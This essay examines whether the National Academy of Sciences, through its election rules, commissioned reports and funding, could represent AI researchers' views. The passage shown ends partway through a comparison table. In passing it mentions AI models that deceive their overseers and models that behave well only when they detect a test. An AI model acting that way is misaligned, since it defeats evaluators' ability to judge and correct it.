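# Whether a body like the National Academy of Sciences could speak for AI researchers

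## What it means for a body to speak for scientists

A national academy of sciences is a society of eminent scientists that also advises its country's government. The American one is the National Academy of Sciences (NAS), which Congress chartered in 1863. Its members elect new members, and it works with two sister academies, one for engineering and one for medicine, to publish expert reports that journalists and officials often treat as the view of American scientists. Machine learning, the field behind current AI systems, has no such body. Governments deciding how to regulate AI still want to know what experts in it think, and some researchers have proposed ways for those experts to tell them.

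Members of Congress ran into this gap in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him and that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. The top Democrat on one congressional committee said, "I think he's wrong." It isn't obvious which claim the lawmaker meant. Coxon had described what a group of people believe, but the lawmaker, who went on to complain of "extreme predictions", seems to have been disputing whether the prediction is true. Neither could point to a body that had looked into either question on behalf of the field.

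Legislators mostly avoid this problem by choosing individuals to hear from. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Two weeks later, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. He called this a personal guess in the text of his talk (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

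These may well be the right people to hear from. But a senator who listens to all four still can't tell whether most AI researchers agree with them. Javeline, in *How Policymakers Can Get a Rigorous Assessment of Scientific Opinion*, described the same trouble in 2013 for science in general: legislators have no guidelines for deciding whose testimony represents a field, so they tend to invite the famous and the well connected, and the other side does likewise. For AI the gap is still wider. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, looked for any established process by which AI researchers form a scientific consensus on policy and found none. (NeurIPS is the largest machine learning conference, and Bommasani wants it to take on the job.)

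### Opinion, evidence and advice

"Speaking for" a field can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of support.

A *report of opinion* is a claim about what share of researchers hold a view. Coxon's sentence is one, though it gives no number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the respondents to a survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a probability of 5% or more to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both figures can be true, since someone can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something nearer and likelier. But a legislator would get a very different picture of the field from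 each figure alone. A report of opinion can be accurate even if the researchers are wrong. To trust one, a reader needs to know who counted as a researcher, how the surveyors found them, how many replied and exactly what they were asked.

An *assessment of evidence* is a claim about what the available evidence supports, regardless of who believes it. The main AI example is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts wrote after a 2023 summit of governments commissioned it. Bommasani classes it as evidence synthesis, meaning that it gathers and weighs existing findings, and considers it the best such work available for AI policy. Counting how many researchers believe a claim doesn't help with this kind of assessment, because an honest assessor has to report that the evidence is thin even if nine in ten believe the claim. Readers need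 to be able to see which studies the assessment used, why it preferred those to others, and who checked the draft. Health policy has a formal system for scoring evidence, called GRADE. AI has no system as settled as that, and the International AI Safety Report relied on its writers' own judgement of which sources were good enough, without requiring peer review.

A *recommendation* is a claim about what someone should do. In 2024 a group of experts convened by the NAS published an editorial on AI in scientific research. They advised scientists to disclose which AI tools they use and model makers to publish details of their training data, and they asked for a new strategic council to issue regular guidance, according to the National Academies' *Human Accountability and Responsibility Needed to Protect Scientific Integrity* (2024). Those conclusions depend on evidence, but also on how much one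 values openness when it takes up scientists' time or reveals companies' secrets. Expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority over that trade-off, so a credible recommendation needs to state its value judgements openly enough for readers with different values to see where they disagree.

One of Bommasani's examples shows how easily the three can be confused. The Biden administration required developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, on the theory that training compute is a usable proxy for danger. Researchers disagree about that. "Most AI researchers think compute is a poor proxy" would be a report of opinion. "Compute predicts risk poorly" would be an assessment of evidence, and it could be true even if most researchers thought otherwise. "The government should drop the compute threshold" would be a recommendation,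 and someone could accept both of the other claims but reject this one, for example because compute is easier to measure than the alternatives. Bommasani makes a similar distinction. He thinks scientists can usefully agree on which tests of AI models are trustworthy and what they cost to run, but that deciding how much burden a law should impose goes beyond science.

Official reports often combine assessments and recommendations under one institution's name. In November 2026 a National Academies committee reported on the January 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* describes the committee's finding that the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army had not adequately dealt with long-standing weaknesses in their safety systems, and its recommendations for changes at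 both agencies and action by Congress.

Unlike these claims, *consensus formation* is an activity, in which experts argue in an organised way until they agree where they can. It differs from a survey because it can change experts' views. After a year of meetings, the participants may hold a view that colleagues who did not take part do not share. Bommasani sets two tests for it. The process has to be legitimate, meaning that the participants are scientists and that scientists can easily take part. The result has to be credible, meaning that it comes from such a process, rests on evidence and reflects real agreement without outside coercion. An *academy-style body*, one whose existing members elect new ones for distinction and which issues expert reports in its own name, looks strong on expertise but weak on easy participation, a deliberate weakness that dates from the founding of the NAS.

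### The charter and what grew from it

Louis Agassiz, a Harvard naturalist, and Alexander Dallas Bache, who ran the government's Coast Survey, did the most to create the NAS. The historian Daniel Kevles tells the story in a lecture printed in *The National Academy of Sciences at 150* (Olson). Agassiz wanted membership to recognize original scientific achievement. Bache wanted a group of authoritative scientists who could protect public policy from "charlatans and pretenders". They modeled the academy on the French Academy of Sciences, which chose its own members. They acted without telling their friend Joseph Henry, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who suspected that people might think such an academy "at variance with our democratic institutions". On March 3, 1863, the Senate passed the bill creating the academy by voice vote, the House passed it without comment a few hours later,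 and Abraham Lincoln signed it that evening.

The Act that created the National Academy of Sciences names fifty founding members and lets the members write their own rules and fill their own vacancies. Their one duty under the Act is to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever any department of the government calls on the Academy. The government pays the actual expenses of this work, and the Academy may take no payment beyond that. The Act does not direct the Academy to find out what American scientists think, or to represent them. Congress set it up to advise the government when asked, and the Academy's *Governing Documents* still describes the charter as creating an "independent honorary and consulting body".

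For fifty years the government hardly consulted the Academy. Olson, citing Kevles, reports that it received thirteen requests in its first five years, on matters such as ships' compasses and the purity of whiskey, but only eight between 1890 and 1913. This was partly because Henry, who became president after Bache, established the tradition that the Academy would not volunteer advice. It was also because the members' expertise no longer covered what the government needed to know. The Academy had no social scientists and hardly anyone from scientific medicine, and it repeatedly refused to admit engineers, including Thomas Edison. Specialised societies that any working scientist could join took over much of the advising. The physicist who started one of them, the American Physical Society, resented the Academy as a body to which "few of us can hope to belong".

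In June 1916, during the First World War, the Academy created the National Research Council at the formal request of President Woodrow Wilson. The Council drew scientists and engineers from universities, companies and the government, whether or not they were Academy members. An executive order of May 1918 asked the Academy to make the Council permanent, though Wilson first made sure that the Council would have no authority over the government's own scientific agencies. According to Kevles, the Council became the Academy's operating arm and did much that the Academy was badly equipped to do because it had so few members from so few disciplines.

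That is still roughly the arrangement. The amended text of Wilson's order, in the U.S. Code's *Patriotic and National Observances, Ceremonies, and Organizations*, describes the Council as the "principal operating agency" of the academies of sciences and engineering. The National Academy of Engineering was founded in 1964 and the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, in 1970, both under the 1863 charter. The three run their advisory work together as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (the *National Academies*), and the NAS oversees the Council, as the National Academies' *Purpose* sets out. They are best known for the *consensus study*, a report in which an appointed committee answers a set question with text that its members agree on.

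### Members and committees

The name covers two groups, which outsiders often confuse. The members are scientists whom other members have elected to honour their life's work. The committees are appointed by the National Academies to answer particular questions. Some people belong to both. According to the National Academies' *Commitment to Service*, about 6,000 experts volunteer for the organisation's projects each year, "including but not limited to" elected members.

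Membership brings little obligation to do any of this work. According to an archived copy of the National Academies' *Membership Frequently Asked Questions*, members of the sciences and engineering academies have no formal duties, though the organisation encourages them to sit on study committees. Only the medical academy expects new members to be willing to serve. Annenberg Classroom's civics guide *National Academies* states that membership includes a duty to serve on committees, but this is true only of the medical academy. The error is small, but it encourages the impression that a few thousand elected scientists jointly produce the reports.

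Academy members have sometimes disliked what went out under their name. Around 1970, Richard Lewontin and Bruce Wallace resigned in protest at the Academy's military studies. The historian Peter Westwick, also in Olson, says the dispute was partly about the Academy's relation to the Council's reports. The Academy kept doing classified work and promised members unclassified summaries of it, but a review in the 1980s found that few members knew about the policy.

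When a newspaper reports that the Academy found something, the finding normally comes from a committee appointed for that one question. The NAS could therefore appoint an excellent committee on machine learning even if it had few machine learning researchers among its members. But the committee's authority would come from its own competence and procedure, and the distinction of several thousand members who did not work on the report would add very little.

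National academies elsewhere, including the Royal Society in London, mostly share the honorary side of this model but differ in how they advise. *The Role of National Academies in Science Advice to Governments* (2017), from INGSA, an international network for science advisers, describes a 2017 workshop in which the Royal Society took part. Participants reported that academies most often choose their own topics, and that government requests make up a smaller though perhaps growing share. They disagreed about whether academies should recommend policies. Some thought academies failed in their public duty if they kept quiet when the evidence pointed to a policy, while others had found that recommending one was the quickest way to be ignored. The Soviet and Chinese academies were subordinate to the state, which in Westwick's view gave them more direct influence and less independence.

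### Why an academy stands in for the field

Committees write the reports and nobody polls the members, but outsiders treat the result as what scientists think, mostly because there is hardly any alternative. In Times Higher Education's *‘Institute for scientific facts’ aims to smash fake news*, the Durham philosopher Peter Vickers said that nobody has ever had a reliable way to measure what scientists as a whole think. He described earlier attempts as small, with fewer than 2,000 responses each.

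Vickers, Adamo and colleagues tried to build a way to measure scientific opinion, which they describe in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries a single statement to agree or disagree with. They got 6,807 answers, or about a third, which is a good response rate for a survey of this size. But the statement was that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and they picked it partly because they wanted to improve the method before trying a more controversial one. They surveyed physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences, but not computer science. They also left out scientists in industry, whose email addresses are rarely public. A poll of AI researchers that left out industry would miss many of the people Coxon was talking about.

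An academy, by contrast, has a recognised name, a procedure it can describe and a published text that anyone can quote. The Journalist's Resource, a site for reporters, lists consensus statements from organisations such as the NAS alongside expert surveys as ways to learn what scientists agree on. The Annenberg guide goes further and presents the Academies' strongest statements as representing "significant scientific consensus". Participants in the INGSA workshop thought academy reviews could be seen as the scientific consensus "of the moment".

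How well a committee's review of the literature can substitute for a poll of experts depends on the field. Javeline says that in a mature science, published findings and expert opinion converge until they may be the same thing. A competent committee that reads the literature on smoking and cancer, for example, will reach the same conclusion as a poll of cancer researchers. In a young field with few published results, she recommends surveying the experts directly, because their views can't yet be learned from the literature. AI risk looks much more like a young field. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which are what Congress was asking about in September 2026.

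The National Academies did respond to that month's alarm. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, listed their recent work on AI in scientific research, employment, biotechnology and cybersecurity, and quoted the NAS president, Neil Shubin, on their part in "helping guide decision-makers". A legislator could learn a fair amount about particular risks from those projects, but none of the four was designed to measure how many AI researchers share Coxon's fear.

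## How the National Academy of Sciences elects its members

Nobody can apply to join the National Academy of Sciences. Outsiders may suggest names informally, but only members can submit a formal nomination, according to the academy's *Membership Overview*. The decision then passes through the nominee's discipline, a committee, and finally the whole voting membership. Reed College's *National Academy of Sciences* uses the term "self-perpetuating", which fits better than "self-nominated" because the members as a group choose their successors.

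### From nomination to election

The bylaws of the National Academy of Sciences (2025), which took their present form in June 2025, set the election rules. The Academy divides its members into sections by discipline and groups the sections into six classes. Most computer scientists are in Section 34, Computer and Information Sciences, which belongs to the class for engineering and applied sciences. The Academy can elect at most 120 new members each year, and its governing Council divides those places among the classes. Suppose a nominee's class has 20 places, as it would under an equal split, and her section casts 100 ballots.

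A member first nominates a candidate, who must be a US citizen. The nomination consists of a citation of up to 50 words, a statement of up to 250 words on the candidate's scientific accomplishments, and a list of up to 12 publications. The bylaws don't require anything about the candidate's policy experience or financial ties.

Sections can narrow the list of candidates before any formal vote. *NAS Section Procedures* gives the rules that several sections adopted between 2007 and 2011. The physics section sorted candidates through subfield panels, each of which could endorse up to four. The chemistry section held two preliminary ballots and a meeting before the later ballots. On the second preliminary ballot, each member had to place exactly six candidates in each of three grades, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and could also take one point away from one candidate.

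The first formal ballot goes out by September 20. Our nominee needs 40 percent of the votes cast, or 40 of the 100. The second ballot goes out by November 1 and requires two-thirds, or 67 votes. If she gets between 40 and 66 votes on the second ballot, she is not elected that year but is considered again the next year.

With 67 votes, her nomination goes to her class's membership committee, which meets by the start of March. The committee consists of the section chairs, one or two more members from each section, and up to three people added by the Council. It ranks the nominees from all the sections in the class and can list up to one and a half times as many names as there are places, or 30 names for 20 places.

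Every voting member of the Academy then receives the lists from all six classes, along with the nomination forms and a record of the earlier votes. On this preference ballot, each voter must support between a third and two-thirds of the names in each class, or 10 to 20 of the 30. A ballot that breaks this rule in any class doesn't count, so an immunologist who wants a say in choosing immunologists has to vote on computer scientists too. In each class, the 20 nominees with the most votes go on a first list and the other ten on a second.

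The final vote is at the annual meeting in April. The president and the section chairs can propose swapping names between the two lists, which requires a majority vote of the members present. The members then elect most of the first list in a single vote, which requires a two-thirds majority. But any member can call for a separate discussion of one nominee, and if a third of the voters agree, that nominee is removed from the list and needs two-thirds in a separate vote. The quorum is only 100 members. If exactly 100 voted, 34 could reject a nominee who had ranked near the top in the preference ballot, which has a much larger electorate.

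The whole process is private, and members must not share their discussions of nominees with anyone who wasn't a member at the time, including people who join later. Outsiders can see who was elected, but they usually can't find out which other nominees were considered or why they weren't chosen.

### Foreign researchers and side routes

Scientists who aren't US citizens can join only as international members. They can't hold office or vote in Academy elections, but they can endorse candidates, and a section may let them take part in its preliminary ballots. The Council draws up the slate of international nominees, who need a two-thirds vote at the annual meeting. The number elected each year can't exceed a quarter of the members elected that year, or 30 if the Academy fills all 120 places. No more than 15 percent of the international members elected in a year can live in the United States,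 so the most there can be is four.

That matters more for machine learning than for a field whose leading figures are mostly American. The National Academy of Sciences' *2025 NAS Election* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian who led the International AI Safety Report, among the 30 international members, whom it describes as "nonvoting". A foreign citizen at a laboratory in San Francisco would also be unable to vote as a member, and would be competing for one of the four places.

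The bylaws also allow nominations that don't depend on a single section. Two sections can consider a nominee jointly, which suits someone who works between computer science and statistics. The nominee then needs only 25 percent in each section on the first ballot and a majority of their combined votes on the second. The Council can appoint a *temporary nominating group* to look for people the sections might miss, and this group runs the same ballots as a section. Between 20 and 30 members can also form a *voluntary nominating group* by signing a petition, with no more than 5 from one institution and 12 from one section. Their nominee goes straight to a class committee. The Council can make this kind of nomination without collecting signatures.

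So the Academy could elect more machine learning researchers without changing its rules. They would still count toward the cap of 120, and members from every other field would vote on them.

### Who gets in

On April 28, 2026, the National Academy of Sciences announced the election of 120 members and 25 international members, bringing the totals to 2,705 and 557. Voting membership had grown by only 43 in a year, because deaths and other departures offset most of the elections. With turnover this slow, today's membership largely reflects elections held decades ago.

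The record on women shows how slowly the membership changes. Sankaran reported in *Nine Women Among 60 Scientists Elected To NAS* that in 1994 women were 85 of the 1,710 active members (5 percent) and 9 of the 60 people elected that year. In 2021, women were 59 of the 120 new members but only slightly more than a fifth of all members, according to Times Higher Education's *National Academy of Sciences votes in new class with gender equity* (2021).

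The most careful study of what gets people elected is *Gender gaps at the academies* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2023), which covers psychology, economics and mathematics from 1960 to 2019. The researchers couldn't see who had been nominated, so they treated everyone who had published in a field's 13 to 16 most influential journals as a possible candidate, and estimated each person's chance of election from publications, citations and sex. Doubling a researcher's citations roughly doubled the chance of election, and new members were typically in the top 5 percent of their field by citations.

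Card and colleagues found suggestive evidence that women faced a higher bar than men before 1980. In the 2010s, women were more likely to be elected to the NAS than men with similar records, and in mathematics they were about 3.2 times as likely. The study does not establish whether voters were making up for obstacles women had faced in getting published and cited or wanted a more diverse academy.

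The study reports how long new NAS members had waited to be elected, but not their ages. Those elected between 2000 and 2019 had first published in one of those top journals 28 to 33 years earlier on average, depending on the field, compared with 19 to 26 years in the 1960s and 1970s. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, took off around 2012. At the recent pace, a researcher who first published in one of those journals then would be elected between 2040 and 2045.

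That projection is only a rough guide, because machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and Card and colleagues warn that their method suits such fields less well. There are also exceptions, such as John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whom the Academy elected in 2026, nine years after he finished his doctorate, though he had won a Nobel Prize in the meantime.

Members are also concentrated at a few universities. Leiter Reports (2022), the blog of the philosopher Brian Leiter, counted 188 members at Harvard, 164 at Stanford, 125 at Berkeley, 120 at MIT and 89 at Princeton. Those 686 people were more than a quarter of the membership at the time. Leiter thought this partly reflected a "rich get richer" effect, though he granted that the top universities are very strong in science. Of the 120 members elected in 2026, 40 listed one of the same five universities as their employer.

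### How many work on machine learning

The Academy's announcement gives each new member's job but not their research topic, so any count depends on the rule. A reasonable one is to include people whose main research consists of designing, building or analysing systems that learn from data. By that rule the 2026 class has four machine learning researchers, or about 3 percent:

- Peter Bartlett of Berkeley, who works on the theory of machine learning, according to MIT LIDS's *Peter Bartlett*
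- Jianqing Fan of Princeton, a professor of statistics and machine learning
- John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins
- Dan Jurafsky of Stanford, who works on computer processing of language

Fan and Jurafsky are debatable cases, since Fan is at least as much a statistician as an AI researcher and Jurafsky is also a linguist. A looser rule would add the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and Eero Simoncelli, whose work overlaps with the field, for a total of six. A rule requiring the words "machine learning" in the job title would leave only Fan. None of the 25 international members qualifies under the main rule.

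Some of these people enter the Academy through statistics. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *National Academy of Sciences new members* (2026) lists six of the institute's members and fellows in the 2026 class, including Bartlett and Fan.

Only three of the 120 listed a company as their employer: Jumper, Andrei Broder of Google Research and Cleve Moler of the software firm MathWorks. Nobody came from OpenAI or Anthropic. A class like this has the same gap as a poll of AI researchers that leaves out industry.

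The member directory of the National Academy of Sciences lists each member under a primary section and sometimes a secondary one. Section 34 has a little over 80 living members, about 2.5 percent of the Academy, including international members, who can't vote. Most are known mainly for work on algorithms, cryptography, computer architecture or networks. About ten work mainly on machine learning by the rule above, among them Yann LeCun, Daphne Koller, Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire. The section count misses some relevant people, such as a Berkeley member whose primary section is applied mathematics and whose secondary section is computer science.

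No register of active machine learning researchers exists, but NeurIPS alone received more than 20,000 papers in 2025, most with several authors. If the field has 20,000 active researchers, which is a conservative estimate, all of Section 34 would equal 0.4 percent of it, and the section's ten or so machine learning specialists would equal 0.05 percent.

A few hundred well-chosen researchers could represent the views of 20,000 quite accurately, so an academy's small size relative to the sciences it covers isn't much of an objection by itself. But members choose each other for distinction, which makes them far from a random sample, and ten people are too few to show how opinion divides even among distinguished researchers. Electing more of them wouldn't fix this soon. If the Council found ten extra places a year for machine learning, the 100 people elected over a decade would make up only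 about 3 percent of the membership.

### The quarrel over honours

The physicist Richard Feynman explained in a 1981 BBC interview that he resigned from the Academy because its members seemed mainly occupied with deciding who was illustrious enough to join them.

Feynman complained about vanity, but a more practical worry is that members will nominate people they know, which favours those who are already well connected. The concentration in five universities fits that worry, though it could also arise if those universities hired the best scientists. The National Academy of Sciences' *13 Frontiers of Science Alumni Elected to NAS Membership* (2026) reports that 387 members, 11.8 percent of the total, are alumni of Frontiers of Science, the Academy's own programme of meetings for younger scientists. The meetings may have introduced them to future voters, or the organisers may have been good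 at spotting talent.

Some sections have tried to limit favouritism. Under procedures from around 2010, geologists couldn't nominate anyone from their own institution. Physicists who wanted to bypass the screening panels needed two further endorsements from members in different cities. Physics and chemistry had committees to look for candidates from groups and subfields the Academy tended to overlook.

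The best-known fight over an election concerned Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist whom the Academy rejected twice in the 1980s. Mervis reported in *A Look Inside NAS Election Process* that Huntington was president of the American Political Science Association, the leading society in his discipline, when the Academy rejected him the second time. The Yale mathematician Serge Lang led the opposition, arguing that Huntington had used mathematical notation to make political judgements look scientific.

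The vote may show that the system failed, because people from other disciplines overruled those who knew the work best, or that it worked, because the main reason to let outsiders vote is to catch weak work that a discipline tolerates. Which reading is right depends on whether Lang's criticism was sound, and the vote couldn't settle that. Machine learning researchers could face the same difficulty, since their nominees also have to persuade scientists who may not share their standards of evidence.

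The dispute also drew attention to how the Academy divided what were then 60 places a year among five classes. The bylaws required each class's share to remain "strictly confidential", and several current and former Council members admitted to Mervis that the quotas weren't entirely rational. Under the present bylaws the process is more open, at least to members, who can discuss the allocations at the annual meeting before the Council settles them.

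Defenders of election by peers can point to the quality of the members it selects. In *Citation Records Reflect Broad Influence of NAS Members*, Martello acknowledged complaints about politics and favouritism but argued that a full study would show the members to be among the country's most notable scientists. Later findings by Card and colleagues mostly support this, to the extent that citations measure quality. It is also hard for outsiders to interfere. No president, agency or company can appoint a member, and only the Council can expel one, by a two-thirds vote after a review under the Academy's code of conduct. A company that wanted its own people elected would have to win over a section and then voters from every science.

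These are real strengths, and a machine learning body without them would be easier to capture. But they lend less support to the Academy's claim to expertise on AI. A brilliant record in cryptography is good evidence of ability, but a member with that record may not have kept up with research on how AI models deceive their overseers.

### What the members vote on

The bylaws provide for votes on new members, officers, Council members, section chairs and the bylaws themselves. In February 2026, for instance, the Academy announced the election of Neil Shubin as its next president, according to its *Featured News*. The bylaws contain no procedure for members to approve a report or say whether they agree with its findings.

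The Academy's rules don't rule out a vote on a scientific or policy question. The agenda of the annual business meeting ends with "other business", and a member could presumably propose a resolution then. But a quorum is 100 members, so a resolution could pass with 51 votes, less than 2 percent of the voting membership. Even a unanimous vote by those 100 would be weak evidence of what the other 2,600 think.

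Members can take a political position together by signing a letter. In March 2025 about 1,900 elected members of the three National Academies published the *Public Statement on Supporting Science for the Benefit of All Citizens*. They accused the Trump administration of "gutting funding for research, firing thousands of scientists" and pressing researchers to change or drop their work for ideological reasons. They signed as individuals and did not speak for the Academies.

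Academy members who sign a public letter can still benefit from some of the institution's standing. In the *Letter to Congress Requesting Protection of Science Funding in the FY26 Budget*, signers listed their Academy membership next to their other honours. The computer scientist David Patterson's entry even includes his section number, 34. A reader could easily think that the Academy had endorsed the request.

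The 1,900 signatures show that many eminent scientists were alarmed enough to sign the letter, but not what the other members thought. Members who disagreed, feared losing a grant or never saw the letter would all be missing from the list.

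## Who commissions and pays for Academy reports

The committees that write Academy reports rarely choose their own subject, unlike the members who signed the March 2025 letter. Normally a government agency pays for advice it wants, or Congress tells an agency to commission it. The Academies then negotiate with the agency, called the *sponsor*, over exactly what questions the committee will answer.

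### From request to contract

Suppose the Commerce Department wants to know whether companies' safety tests for AI models are any good, and an official contacts the National Academies. The Academies describe the next steps in an account of their process, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) reprinted.

Academies staff and board members work out with the department which questions the study will address, how long it will take and what it will cost. A *statement of task* sets out the questions and the study's limits. It also affects who joins the committee, because the staff look for the expertise the questions require. If the task mentions only the design of tests, the staff have no reason to recruit an economist who studies why companies rush to release their models.

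The executive committee of the National Research Council's Governing Board then has to approve the task, the work plan and the budget. This step often leads to changes. The board occasionally turns a study down because the sponsor has framed it badly or it falls outside the Academies' remit. If the board approves, the department signs a contract and pays, and the Academies appoint a committee. The department gets the report only after outside review is complete.

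A committee that decides halfway through a study that it has the wrong question can't change the question on its own. Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, a substantive change to the task needs internal approval and the agreement of every sponsor.

### Control over the question and over the answer

Most of the rules that protect a committee from its sponsor apply only after the statement of task is written. The sponsor can't see the report before the review ends. Reviewers, whose names the committee doesn't know, check that the evidence supports each finding. Drafts and reviewers' comments stay confidential even after publication. These rules make it difficult for a sponsor to buy the findings it wants, but it can still avoid an unwelcome question by leaving it out of the task.

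One review rule strengthens the sponsor's control over the subject. The National Academies ask reviewers whether a report "fully addresses the approved study Statement of Task without exceeding it". If the committee in the example finds that the tests miss models that behave well only when they detect a test, it can say so. But if it also recommends that companies stop training larger models until better tests exist, the reviewers should tell it to remove that recommendation, unless the department asked about the issue. Readers of the published report then couldn't tell whether the committee had rejected a pause, disagreed about one or never discussed it.

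The Academies have some say over the questions they study. Besides requiring the board's approval, they check whether a sponsor is suitable and refuse work that appears to have a "foregone conclusion". They can stop a bad study this way, but to start one that no sponsor has commissioned, they must find the money elsewhere.

Two of the Academies' rules might also exclude the question that worried Congress in September 2026, whether AI could kill everyone within a few years. The Academies won't take on work "for which an evidence base is insufficient", and they try to avoid projects that would require value judgements. There is little direct evidence about AI catastrophes, and how much risk to accept is a value judgement, so a strict board could refuse on either ground. The rule about values can't be absolute, since committees do recommend policies, as the committee on the Reagan National collision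 did. A more willing board would probably accept a narrower question, such as how well current tests detect deception by AI models. A committee could answer that properly in a year, and the answer would be useful, but it wouldn't address what the members of Congress were asking.

The Academies held a three-day workshop on how funders influence health research, which the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know summarises in *National Academies report examines sponsor influence on health research*. The summary lists influence over a study's scope and specific questions, as well as biased analysis and reporting. The Academies' own rules are much stronger against biased reporting than against a sponsor's choice of scope.

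### Where the money comes from

The National Academy of Sciences' *Report of the Treasurer for the Year Ended December 31, 2015* (2016) lists payments from sponsors as one of the Academy's two major sources of income. Many of those sponsors are federal agencies. *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Academy's federal revenue declined slightly over the following decade but still made up nearly half of all its revenue in 2024. Most of the federal money came from the departments of Transportation, Defense, and Health and Human Services and from the National Science Foundation.

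The government provides nearly half of the Academy's total revenue, but its share of the funding for advisory work is larger, because total revenue also includes gifts and investment income. In its tax filing for 2024, the National Academy of Sciences reported spending $191.8 million on work for the US government and $100.1 million on privately funded work. Those figures include grants that the Academy passed on to others, which made up $19.5 million of the government work and $46 million of the private work. Without the grants, the totals are $172 million and $54 million, so the government's share is about three-quarters.

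The Academy is rich enough to pay for some studies itself, but not for its whole advisory operation. ProPublica, a news organisation that compiles tax filings, lists the Academy's net assets at the end of 2024 as $1.34 billion. The Academy's governing Council caps yearly spending from the investment portfolio at 5 percent of its recent average value, and it held spending to 4 percent from 2021 to 2023, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of the Treasurer* (2024). At 4 percent, the Academy would need a portfolio of about $4.7 billion to cover everything the National Research Council spent in 2025.

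### The cuts of 2025

The Academies were already in financial trouble before Donald Trump returned to office, with deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023 (Wadman, 2025, *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*). Then the new administration began cancelling contracts. By June 2025 the Research Council had laid off more than 50 people, and as many as 250 stood to lose their jobs. Marcia McNutt, then president of the NAS, told staff about a painful reorganisation. The plan was to merge the Research Council's programme units into two new centres and close up to a fifth of its advisory boards (Mervis, 2025, *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm*).

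The Research Council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000, according to *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang also gives the main figures from the financial report that the Academy released on July 31, 2026. The Research Council's spending fell 8 percent, from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. Spending on its own work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell 14 percent, while money that it mostly passes on to others, for example as fellowships, rose 12 percent.

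A spokesperson warned Zhang against using these figures to measure cancelled awards, because one year's spending often comes from awards made in earlier years. The Academy as a whole had a surplus of $3.6 million in 2025. It froze hiring, received more in donations and collected almost four times as much in membership dues as the year before.

The mix of payers changed too. The Research Council spent 27 percent less money from the National Science Foundation and 20 percent less from NASA, but 10 percent more from the Department of Energy. The National Academies accept that their federal work "will evolve to reflect changing federal priorities", which is reasonable for an organisation that exists to advise the government. But because the list of Academy reports depends heavily on what agencies wanted to know and could pay for, it is a poor guide to what scientists consider important.

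Private money didn't fully protect studies from the cuts. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current consensus study, told Zhang that staff shortages had affected even work funded largely by philanthropists, because all the studies rely on the same organisation.

### A report that no agency requested

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This *endangerment finding* was the basis for the agency's authority to regulate them. In late July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind the finding. That month the Department of Energy also published a report in which five authors, whom the Secretary of Energy had picked himself, disputed much of mainstream climate science.

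On August 7 the Academies announced a study of whether the evidence gathered since 2009 still supported the endangerment finding. They promised a report in September, "in time to inform EPA's decision process" (Lowry, 2025, *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence*). Neither the EPA nor Congress had asked for the study, a departure from the Academies' usual practice, according to Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science*. The NAS paid for it from two of its own funds, the Arthur L. Day Fund and an endowment named for its former president Ralph Cicerone and his wife Carol.

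Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton, chaired the committee. Its members included a former consultant to oil and gas companies and a former Chevron fellow, according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. One reviewer had led the government's ocean and weather agency for part of Trump's first term.

The National Academies published the 137-page *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) on September 17, 41 days after the announcement. The committee concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding was accurate, "has stood the test of time" and now has stronger evidence behind it. It called the evidence of harm to human health "beyond scientific dispute", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Science Panel Says Greenhouse Gas Dangers ‘Beyond Dispute’* (2025).

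The Energy Department's authors had come to very different conclusions, though their report is harder to sum up. Legal Planet's *National Academies School the Trump Administration on Gold-standard Science* gives the gist as: carbon dioxide is good for plants, any warming could have natural causes, the economic damage might be smaller than others say, and no US policy would make a detectable difference. That is a hostile summary, from an environmental law blog that strongly opposed the administration. Its comparison of how the two groups worked is more useful, because it consists mostly of facts that a reader can check:

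| | National Academies | Energy Department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 16, from several disciplines | 5, all prominent critics of mainstream climate science |
| Who chose them | The Academies, under written rules on expertise and balance | The Secretary of Energy |
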